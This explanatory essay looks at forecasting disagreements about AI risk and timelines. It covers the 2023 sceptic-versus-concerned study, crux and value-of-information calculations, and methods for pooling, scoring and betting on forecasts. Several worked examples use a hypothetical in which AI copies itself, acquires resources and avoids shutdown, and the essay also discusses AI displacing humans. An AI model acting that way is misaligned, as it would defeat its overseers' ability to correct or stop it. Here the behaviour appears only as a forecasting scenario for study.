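Sometimes two people share no crux. Ana's date might depend on how well AI does unfamiliar work, and Ben's on whether chip production can keep growing. A view can also rest on a dozen small considerations, so that changing your mind about any one of them wouldn't change the view. Some cruxes can't be resolved with evidence. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper that analyses podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Evidence can help with factual and causal premises, but two people who mean different things by "AGI" need to agree on a definition.

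Double crux also assumes that people either hold a belief or drop it. Forecasters work with probabilities, so they need a way to measure how much the answer to a question would change their probabilities.

### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 project

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers thought the discussion had been too shallow because participants had many other questions to answer and some of the experts knew little about machine learning.

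The institute tested this criticism with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article about it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025 (Rosenberg, 2025).

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. They also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants.

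All 22 forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the forum became hostile. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and could question outside experts.

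| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean risk at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean risk at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but the debate may not have been the reason. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and their mean fell although their median rose.

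The gap between the groups' medians shrank by about a fifth when measured in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log odds, which give more weight to changes among small probabilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the long run, or disagreed about much more than AI.

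### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists matched fairly well. Both groups wrote that the sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and thought killing everyone would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought it was hard to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the group's first argument, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Someone can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why other people find it convincing.

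Misunderstanding is still unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the typical concerned participant's forecast was more than 150 times the typical sceptic's even after two months of discussion. However, the project was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would, because the sceptics did more than twice as much work and most of the assigned reading.

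### Measuring how much an answer would matter

To test whether different expectations for 2030 explained the gap, participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the most promising ones into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each. They then spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The staff calculated what each person's forecast of catastrophe should be if it didn't.

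Rosenberg and colleagues used these answers to calculate a question's value of information, which is how much uncertainty a person can expect it to remove. They measured uncertainty with entropy:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If u is the person's present risk estimate and c is the chance that the answer to the question is yes, then:

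value of information = H(u) − [c × H(u if yes) + (1 − c) × H(u if no)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The entropy of her forecast, which measures her uncertainty, is 0.217 now (using base-10 logarithms) and will average 0.213 after she learns the answer. Learning the answer therefore reduces her uncertainty by about 0.0045 on average, or 2%, which was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

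Even an important question has no value of information if its answer would not change the forecast. One sceptic, Eve (all participants' names are aliases), gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI was 3% whether or not this happened.

Six of the questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release. People often discuss these topics as if the answers would settle the argument about AI risk.

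Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group wanted to know whether five named AI safety researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would give those researchers' change of mind no weight. Participants probably expected people they trusted to have a good reason for changing their minds, and weren't planning simply to copy them.

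### The crux that would close 5% of the gap

Information can change two people's forecasts without bringing them together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is how much it should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their risk estimates are p and q, the disagreement is:

D = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

value of discrimination = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

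Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the two people's odds, taking the square root, and converting the result back into a probability. If the formula gives a negative value, the answer is expected to increase the disagreement.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Some version of this question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the median pair, Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned).

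| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes w about 22%. The average D after the answer is therefore 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466. This is about 5% below the present 0.493. In percentage points, the average gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they applied the percentage fall in D to the gap in points.)

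The reduction is small because Blake's estimate hardly changes whatever METR finds, and the gap shrinks only if METR doesn't find the abilities. Even then, Yael's estimate falls by just 3.5 points. If METR does find them, Yael becomes more worried and the gap grows.

Even this narrowing depends on whose probability we use. If we use Yael's 31.5% instead of the compromise, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect her own estimate to go up or down on average. If we use Blake's 15%, the average gap falls to about 20.9 points, so Blake expects future evidence to bring Yael closer to him.

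In principle, a crux could resolve much more of a disagreement. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' invented examples, one person gives catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 40%, but they agree that the risk is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove more than 99% of their disagreement. The participants found no crux close to this one, because they also disagreed about what each answer would imply about the risk.

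The sceptics' low forecasts limited how much they could expect any question to change their minds. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Events before 2030 also provide limited evidence about the following 70 years.

Different expectations about any single question for 2030 therefore explain little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would react to several answers together. If ten independent questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, they would remove about 40% in total. But real questions overlap, and some would widen the gap between the groups. For example, the question about the five safety researchers would increase the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%, because only the concerned participant would respond to the answer.

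### A gap of four centuries

The two groups' long-term expectations explained more of the gap, and much of the difference was about timing. Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The project defined this as AI that outperforms people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median forecast that it would arrive by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

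The two groups gave very different dates by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics expected that a few important tasks would still need people long after AI had learned the rest, as has happened with driverless cars. Some thought AI would run short of useful training data, or that robots would improve more slowly than software. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. So two people can give the same date for powerful AI and still disagree about how much it will change the world.

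It could also hide a disagreement about when the capability will arrive. Two people who both give powerful AI about a 90% chance by 2100 could have median dates of 2035 and 2070. The groups' forecasts of economic growth suggest a difference of this kind. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

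The groups' views on harm look more similar over a longer period. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

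(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Over a thousand years, the sceptics gave about a 30% chance of a very bad outcome and the concerned group about 40%. If a debate considers only the risk by 2100, a later timeline will look like confidence that AI is safe. But time doesn't explain the whole gap. These estimates count a severe fall in well-being the same as extinction, and the groups disagreed most about extinction. For example, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%.

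Some sceptics used a version of the planning fallacy to argue for later dates. They thought powerful AI, like most technology, would take longer to develop than experts expected. But the concerned group was predicting the progress of a whole field, not of its own project.

An ordinary overrun also couldn't explain the gap. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans after about 22 years. Even if that wait overran by the same percentage as the average nuclear waste storage project's budget, the date would move only to the late 2090s. To reach 2450, the wait would have to be about 19 times as long as expected. The sceptics need their other arguments, about robots, data and slow adoption, to justify a date that late.

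### Disagreements that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs that the groups trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics usually started from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each group thought the other was making an extraordinary claim. The sceptics doubted that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would soon die out, and the concerned group doubted that people would remain safe alongside something much cleverer than they are.

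Both groups also estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, but they started from opposite outcomes. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and got a low risk. Some of the concerned group listed everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and got a high risk. Two people can do this with the same facts, and each will feel that the burden of proof is on the other.

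Participants struggled to agree on what evidence means, as their answers to the growth question show. Ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, because this would show how powerful AI had become. Eight would think it less likely, because it would mean people were controlling AI well enough to profit from it. The other four wouldn't change their forecasts. Both of the larger camps included people from each group.

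The evidence for a difference in worldview is suggestive at best, because it comes mostly from participants' comments. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group may not prefer long theoretical arguments in general. People who predict something unprecedented have to explain why the future will differ from the past, while their opponents can point to the past. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have the same people debate a subject unrelated to AI and see whether they reason the same way.

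### What the lack of agreement implies

By Aumann's theorem, participants who shared a prior and trusted each other to reason well should have moved much closer after learning each other's estimates. They didn't, so at least one of these conditions was false. The answers to the questions about people changing their minds are direct evidence of a lack of trust, since each group would learn much more from a change of mind on its own side than from one on the other. Different priors probably contributed too, since the participants exchanged many arguments but little new evidence.

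The result doesn't show which group is right. Another commenter argued that a complicated argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that the argument is weak. This reasoning is unconvincing here because superforecasters earned their record on different kinds of questions, mostly political ones that resolved within a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, they also underestimated AI progress on tests by more than the experts did.

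The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and most had already thought about the subject. Anyone whom the other side's arguments had already persuaded wouldn't have qualified. People new to the question might have changed their views much more, so the result doesn't show that debate never changes minds about AI.

The participants were also debating risk up to 2100. People who disagree about when an automated coder will arrive have a better chance of converging, because they can check their expectations against new measurements every few months. The small movement in 2023 therefore doesn't measure how stubborn people are about timelines.

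### Trees of questions and a joint statement

In its conditional trees project, the Forecasting Research Institute tries to show how several cruxes are related. A conditional tree starts with the question whose answer would give a forecaster the most information about the final outcome, and that answer determines the next question.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. Her first question is whether AI will reliably complete a month's worth of programming by 2028, which she thinks is 60% likely. She would raise her estimate for AGI by 2040 to 65% if it does and lower it to 27.5% if it doesn't. She would then ask whether AI can run a small business by 2030 if the first answer was yes, or whether companies have cut their spending on chips if it was no. She thinks each of these is 50% likely.

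| By 2028 | By 2030 | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes a month's programming | AI runs a small business | 85% |
| AI completes a month's programming | It can't | 45% |
| AI can't complete it | Companies keep spending on chips | 45% |
| AI can't complete it | Companies cut spending | 10% |

The answers to two questions could together move her estimate anywhere from 10% to 85%, although each alone moves it much less. If a second forecaster filled in the same tree, the pair could see whether they disagreed about which events would happen or about what those events would mean. But the tree takes a lot of work, because each new question doubles the number of branches.

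People on opposite sides can also write down what they agree on. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Later that year, the two published a joint statement with several members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but would not be one if it could soon do everything people can do. They also agreed that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, but might still fail at everyday tasks.

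If both sides expect high benchmark scores, those scores can't be a crux, because reaching them wouldn't show which side is right. The authors still disagreed about how likely the more powerful kind of AI is to arrive soon. Nobody recorded their forecasts before and after they wrote the joint statement, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind.

### Using AI to find cruxes

Researchers have begun to use language models to organise debates. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe a dispute between psychologists about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The models extracted each side's claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The psychologists then improved the designs and ran two experiments. After the opposing sides saw the results, their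 confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

The models may have saved time and made the process seem fairer, but Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this collaboration with one that didn't use AI. The experiments probably caused much of the convergence. The participants in the 2023 project had no experimental results, and organising their claims better wouldn't have produced any.

Language models could also help by suggesting cruxes, but they seem to be poor at this even when they only have to predict disagreements among their own forecasts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast each event many times, with about 30 forecasts for each of 15 Metaculus questions and nine for each of 59 college basketball games.

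Reber and colleagues then found cruxes in two ways. In one, a model predicted in advance which questions the forecasts would disagree on. In the other, a model compared finished forecasts in pairs and picked out factual questions that the two answered differently and that could have changed the conclusion. The researchers grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both methods.

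The overlap was smaller than randomly shuffling the cruxes between the two lists would have produced. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that the forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but one thing they actually disagreed about was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Overlap can fall below chance if a model predicts broad themes while the forecasts differ on specific facts.

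Missing information can't explain the basketball result, because the model that named the cruxes had every scouting report the forecasts used. Missing information could explain some of the failure on the Metaculus questions, where that model had only the question and the forecasters could search the web. Finding cruxes in a single finished forecast worked better than naming them in advance, but still missed many of them.

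The 2023 project had a similar problem. Participants and staff proposed cruxes in advance, and several that sounded important turned out to have no value for the median person in either group. Researchers could instead collect the written reasons behind many human forecasts and compare them in pairs, which might reveal disagreements that nobody had thought to mention. But repeated forecasts from one model differ mainly because of chance and the material used for each one, whereas two people may accept all the same facts and still choose different reference classes.

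## Pooling, scoring and betting

A government that must decide this year whether to prepare for AGI can't wait for forecasters to agree. It can combine their forecasts, pay for better ones, or plan for the whole range of predicted dates.

### Three averages of the same forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give AGI by 2050 a 2%, a 20% and a 60% chance.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
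| Mean | (2% + 20% + 60%) ÷ 3 | 27% |
| Median | The middle forecast | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | ∛(0.0204 × 0.25 × 1.5) = 0.197 | 16% |

The last method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the cube root because there are three forecasters, and converts the result back to a probability. Averaging log odds gives the same answer.

The methods differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the most sceptical forecaster went from 2% to 0.002%, the mean would hardly move and the median would stay at 20%, but the geometric mean would fall to 2%. That is a good result if she knows something decisive that the others don't, but a bad one if she was careless, because her mistake would outweigh the other two forecasts.

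Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, uses the geometric mean of odds by default, and the median when the data contain badly calibrated outliers that he can't remove. He defaults to the geometric mean partly because it makes the group update like a single Bayesian. Suppose all three forecasters agree that a new result is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050. The geometric mean gives 37% whether their odds are tripled before or after pooling. Averaging their probabilities gives 43% if the odds are tripled before pooling and 53% if they are tripled after.

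The geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%, which matters for timelines because they cover many dates at once. An example from the LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* can be adapted to three periods: before 2035, 2035 to 2060, and later or never. Each of three forecasters gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each period should get a third, but the geometric mean gives each one 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An analyst could rescale the figures, but then the chance of AGI before 2035 would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other periods. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem.

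### Averaging rival models

The mean is the right choice when the forecasts come from rival models, only one of which is roughly correct. In Sevilla's example, a person works out one timeline assuming that AGI will come from methods like those behind today's language models, and another assuming that it will come from emulated minds.

Suppose one model assumes that scaling is enough and gives AGI by 2050 a 60% chance, while another assumes that a new idea is necessary and gives it 2%. Someone who finds the models equally plausible should forecast 31%. If a discovery then made the scaling model 90% likely, the forecast would rise to 54%. The 31% is a fair probability to bet on, but a planner who sees only that number can't tell that it depends on whether scaling is enough, or that research on this question might be worth paying for.

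Averaging dates loses even more. If one model puts nearly all its probability between 2028 and 2035, and the other between 2055 and 2075, the average of their medians is around 2048, which is very unlikely under both models. Sevilla recommends publishing the number of forecasts and their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For rival models, publishing each model's curve and weight would be better still.

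Real forecasters are harder to classify because most weigh several models before giving an estimate. Sevilla tentatively suggests that the important factor is how much their information differs.

### Extremizing

Sometimes the right combined forecast is outside the range of the individual forecasts. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so the two together divide the odds by nine, and the probability falls to 10%. All three averages would give 25%.

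Extremizing is a rough correction for this. It moves the pooled probability towards 0% or 100% by raising the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 2.5, for example, 60% becomes 73%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. If the best available estimate is 99%, errors can raise a forecast by at most one percentage point but lower it by many, so they pull the mean, though not the median, towards 50%. People also hold back because they know they are missing information. If many people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons could be much more confident. Baron and colleagues have also found cases where the best power is below one, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

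For AI timelines, it isn't even clear whether to raise or lower the pooled forecast. A power of 1.55 would lower the 16% in the first example to 7.5%, but this assumes that the forecasters started from 50%. If they started from 5%, their evidence has on average raised their estimates, and moving the pooled odds further from 5% with the same power gives 29%.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied this second kind of extremizing, which moves the average away from a known prior. They proved that it improves the worst-case result if each additional expert adds less new information than the last. The best extremizing factor in their setting is about 1.73 for large groups. In a comment on Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Neyman said he suspects extremizing makes less sense when the forecasts are close together, because the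 experts then probably know much the same things.

Timeline forecasters read the same benchmark results and each other's reports, so their evidence overlaps. Strongly extremizing their pooled forecast would count the same evidence several times.

### How much pooling helps

Combining forecasts clearly helps on short-term questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median forecast beat about 84% of individuals. But there was only weak evidence that the medians beat a prediction of no change, and they didn't beat a continuation of the current trend. Pooling removes errors that differ between people, but not errors they share, such as underestimating AI's progress on tests.

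Sevilla compared methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Method | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean, extremized from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Geometric mean, extremized from the past rate of "yes" | 0.120 | 0.106 |

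Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than replacing the mean with the geometric mean. Sevilla chose the power in the fourth row after seeing the outcomes, but a power taken from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory did equally well. The method in the last row has an unfair advantage because it uses the share of these same questions that resolved "yes" (36%), and nobody has a past rate of this kind for AGI.

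Pooling can also help when the individual forecasters are poor. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a tournament that began in October 2023. They couldn't distinguish the median's accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people, although an earlier study had found that GPT-4 alone did no better than answering 50% every time. In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved their forecasts after seeing the human median, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. These models are now old, and 31 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy between the two crowds.

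### Paying for honest probabilities

Forecasters will make more effort if they are paid for accuracy, but a badly chosen reward can encourage them to misstate their beliefs. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, people expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes a milestone has a 20% chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The table compares this with her expected scores for other answers, and with a rule that uses the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square.

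| She says | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Lower is better in both columns, so she does best under the Brier score by giving her honest probability and best under the plain difference by saying 0%. Under the Brier score, a misstatement raises her expected score by the square of its size. For example, saying 10% instead of 20% adds 0.1², or 0.01. A contest that pays only the top few scorers can undo the incentive to be honest, because a bold guess has a better chance of finishing first.

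A scoring rule can't reward a forecast about 2050 until that year. At 4% interest, a promise of $100 at the end of 2050 is worth about $39 today. One question also isn't enough to identify good forecasters. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the tournament that first identified superforecasters, puts the number of questions needed to separate skill from luck at around 100.

### Predicting another group's forecast

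In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to pay forecasters before the outcome is known. An organiser divides people with strong records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If the other team is carefully trying to get the right answer, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

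But people can also match each other's estimates without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating pandemic deaths in the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and they all expect such work to lead to the same answer, only the third outcome is stable.

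Another weakness is that a forecaster has no reason to use a fact the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will miss few facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%.

In their first test, they randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed on accuracy, another (the reciprocal group) competed on how well they matched a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no accuracy incentive. By the main measure, the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third. When the researchers scored people's whole ranges, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

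This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the real outcomes accurately, so they had a reason to look for the truth. On a question about 2050, each team would be scored only on how closely it matched the other team. In their second test, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to estimate American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' advice holds up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the country didn't adopt.

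For AI timelines, the biggest danger is a bias that everyone knows about. Suppose someone in 2022 had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, so a reward for matching their forecast would have given her a reason to hide her view. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be valuable even if it improved forecasts only for the next one to five years.

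### Chains of near-term questions

A long forecast can also be split into a series of shorter ones. *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes doing this with yearly markets. If the question were whether AGI will arrive by 2035, the 2027 market would pay out according to whether the 2028 market leaned towards "yes" or "no" 30 days after it opened. Each later market would depend on the next in the same way, and the last would pay out on what actually happened. Traders' money would be tied up for one year instead of eight. The post reports no trial, and the early markets could reward traders for predicting next year's market sentiment, much as reciprocal scoring can reward people for matching a shared bias.

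Organisers can avoid this by using facts for the intermediate steps, as in a conditional tree. A forecast of whether AI will complete a month's programming by 2028 can be scored that year, but much of the disagreement about timelines is in the conditional forecasts of AGI, which can't be scored then. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions didn't show whose long-term views to trust.

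### Prediction markets on distant dates

Traders in a prediction market can profit by correcting a wrong price, but if the contract pays out decades later, they may earn more by investing elsewhere. Suppose one contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2050, another pays $1 if it doesn't, and their prices add up to $1. The three forecasters from the first example could instead earn 4% a year elsewhere, which would turn each dollar into about $2.56 by then. They should pay no more for a contract than its chance of winning divided by 2.56.

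| Forecaster's probability | Buys "yes" if it costs less than | Buys "no" if "yes" costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 cent | 62 cents |
| 20% | 8 cents | 69 cents |
| 60% | 23 cents | 84 cents |

None of the three would trade at any price between 24 and 61 cents, so a price of 50 cents could last for years even though two of them think AGI by 2050 is unlikely. In an extreme case from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a person who wins an even bet after 100 years has doubled their money, while the stock market could easily have multiplied it a hundredfold.

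Page and Clemen (2013) showed that this effect pushes prices towards 50%. Betting on a likely outcome ties up more money than betting on an unlikely one, so traders have less reason to correct the price of a likely outcome. In a large set of real trades, they found that prices were fairly well calibrated close to the deadline but significantly biased for events further ahead. Only traders with a low discount rate could profit from correcting the bias, which helps explain why it persists.

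Some markets now pay interest on bets, which narrows the range of prices at which nobody trades but doesn't eliminate it if traders could earn more elsewhere. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) considers a broker that pays half a percentage point less than the main American interest rate, and estimates that a ten-year bet would still need an edge of about 20% over ordinary investments. A trader who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, also has little reason to buy a contract that pays out when it arrives.

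### Public bets

Two people can bet without a market. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that a milestone will be reached in 2028, and Ben thinks there is a 60% chance. Ben stakes $40 against Ana's $60, which would be a fair bet if the chance were 40%, and each expects to gain $20 on average. Before they can bet, they have to agree on a deadline, a test and a judge, so they may discover that they meant different milestones.

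A bet between Ana and Ben reveals less about their beliefs than stated probabilities would. Anyone watching learns only that Ben's probability is above 40% and Ana's is below that. The result is also weak evidence about who forecasts better, because it is a single outcome.

We learn even less when someone refuses a bet. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at 1% and against it at 10%, but take neither side in between. One reason for such a gap is that the other person's willingness to bet suggests they know something. Public bets therefore come from people confident enough to bet anyway, so the average odds of those bets are a poor guide to what a whole field thinks.

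Like markets, long-dated bets tie up money. The Long Now Foundation's Long Bets site takes real-money bets on socially important questions, including ones about the future of technology. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* adjusted the available bets for what the money could have earned in the stock market, and called the site dysfunctional and poorly structured. Bets on next year's AI systems largely avoid this problem, but they leave open the question of when AGI will arrive.

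### Two numbers instead of one

All these methods produce a probability, which some analysts think is the wrong thing to ask for. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen.

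- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. One side in six certainly has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance.

A person who is asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. That answer doesn't show that half the die is unknown. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and to also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against a claim.

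Lohn applies this to the 2023 debate about AI risk, in which the typical concerned participant thought catastrophe about 250 times as likely as the typical sceptic did. He computes probability as support for a claim divided by total support for and against it. The sceptics could have 0.05% support for catastrophe and 49.95% against it, with the rest assigned to ignorance, which gives a probability of 0.1%. The concerned group could have the same 0.05% in favour but only 0.15% against, which gives 25%. The two groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Lohn says this is mathematically possible, but thinks the participants' comments suggest that they also disagreed about the case in favour.

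The example also shows a weakness in the method. The 25% is based on 0.2% of the possible evidence, so a tiny change in either figure would change the result a lot.

The results are even less stable when experts' judgments are combined. Suppose two independent experts support catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If those shares represent evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4% for both belief and plausibility, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that these strange and varied results are an important shortcoming, and notes that analysts have had much more practice at judging probabilities.

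The best reply to Lohn is that people still have to weigh the possibilities when they make decisions. Suppose preparing for AGI costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if AGI arrives by 2050. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. An official who is given only a belief of 2% and a plausibility of 60% can't tell from them whether to prepare. If she prepares anyway, she is acting as if the chance were above 10%, even if she never states a probability. Baron and colleagues make the related point that the forecasting method with the best Brier score also leads to the best decisions on average, if forecasters don't know what decisions people will base on their forecasts and the probability needed to justify action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

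Lohn's extra questions are still useful to the official. If most of the gap is ignorance, she may do better to spend some of the money on learning more before committing the rest.

### Choosing a method

Averaging forecasts doesn't resolve a disagreement about definitions. In the newest AI Impacts survey, researchers put high-level machine intelligence at 2042 and full automation of labor at 2098. Averaging the two dates would give 2070, which matches neither forecast. People who disagree about definitions need to rewrite the question, and drafting the terms of a bet is a good way to start.

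Forecasters with different information should share it if they can. If they can't, the geometric mean of their odds is a sensible default, with some extremizing if the group has a record of being too cautious. Markets also work well for combining forecasters' information, provided the answer is only months away.

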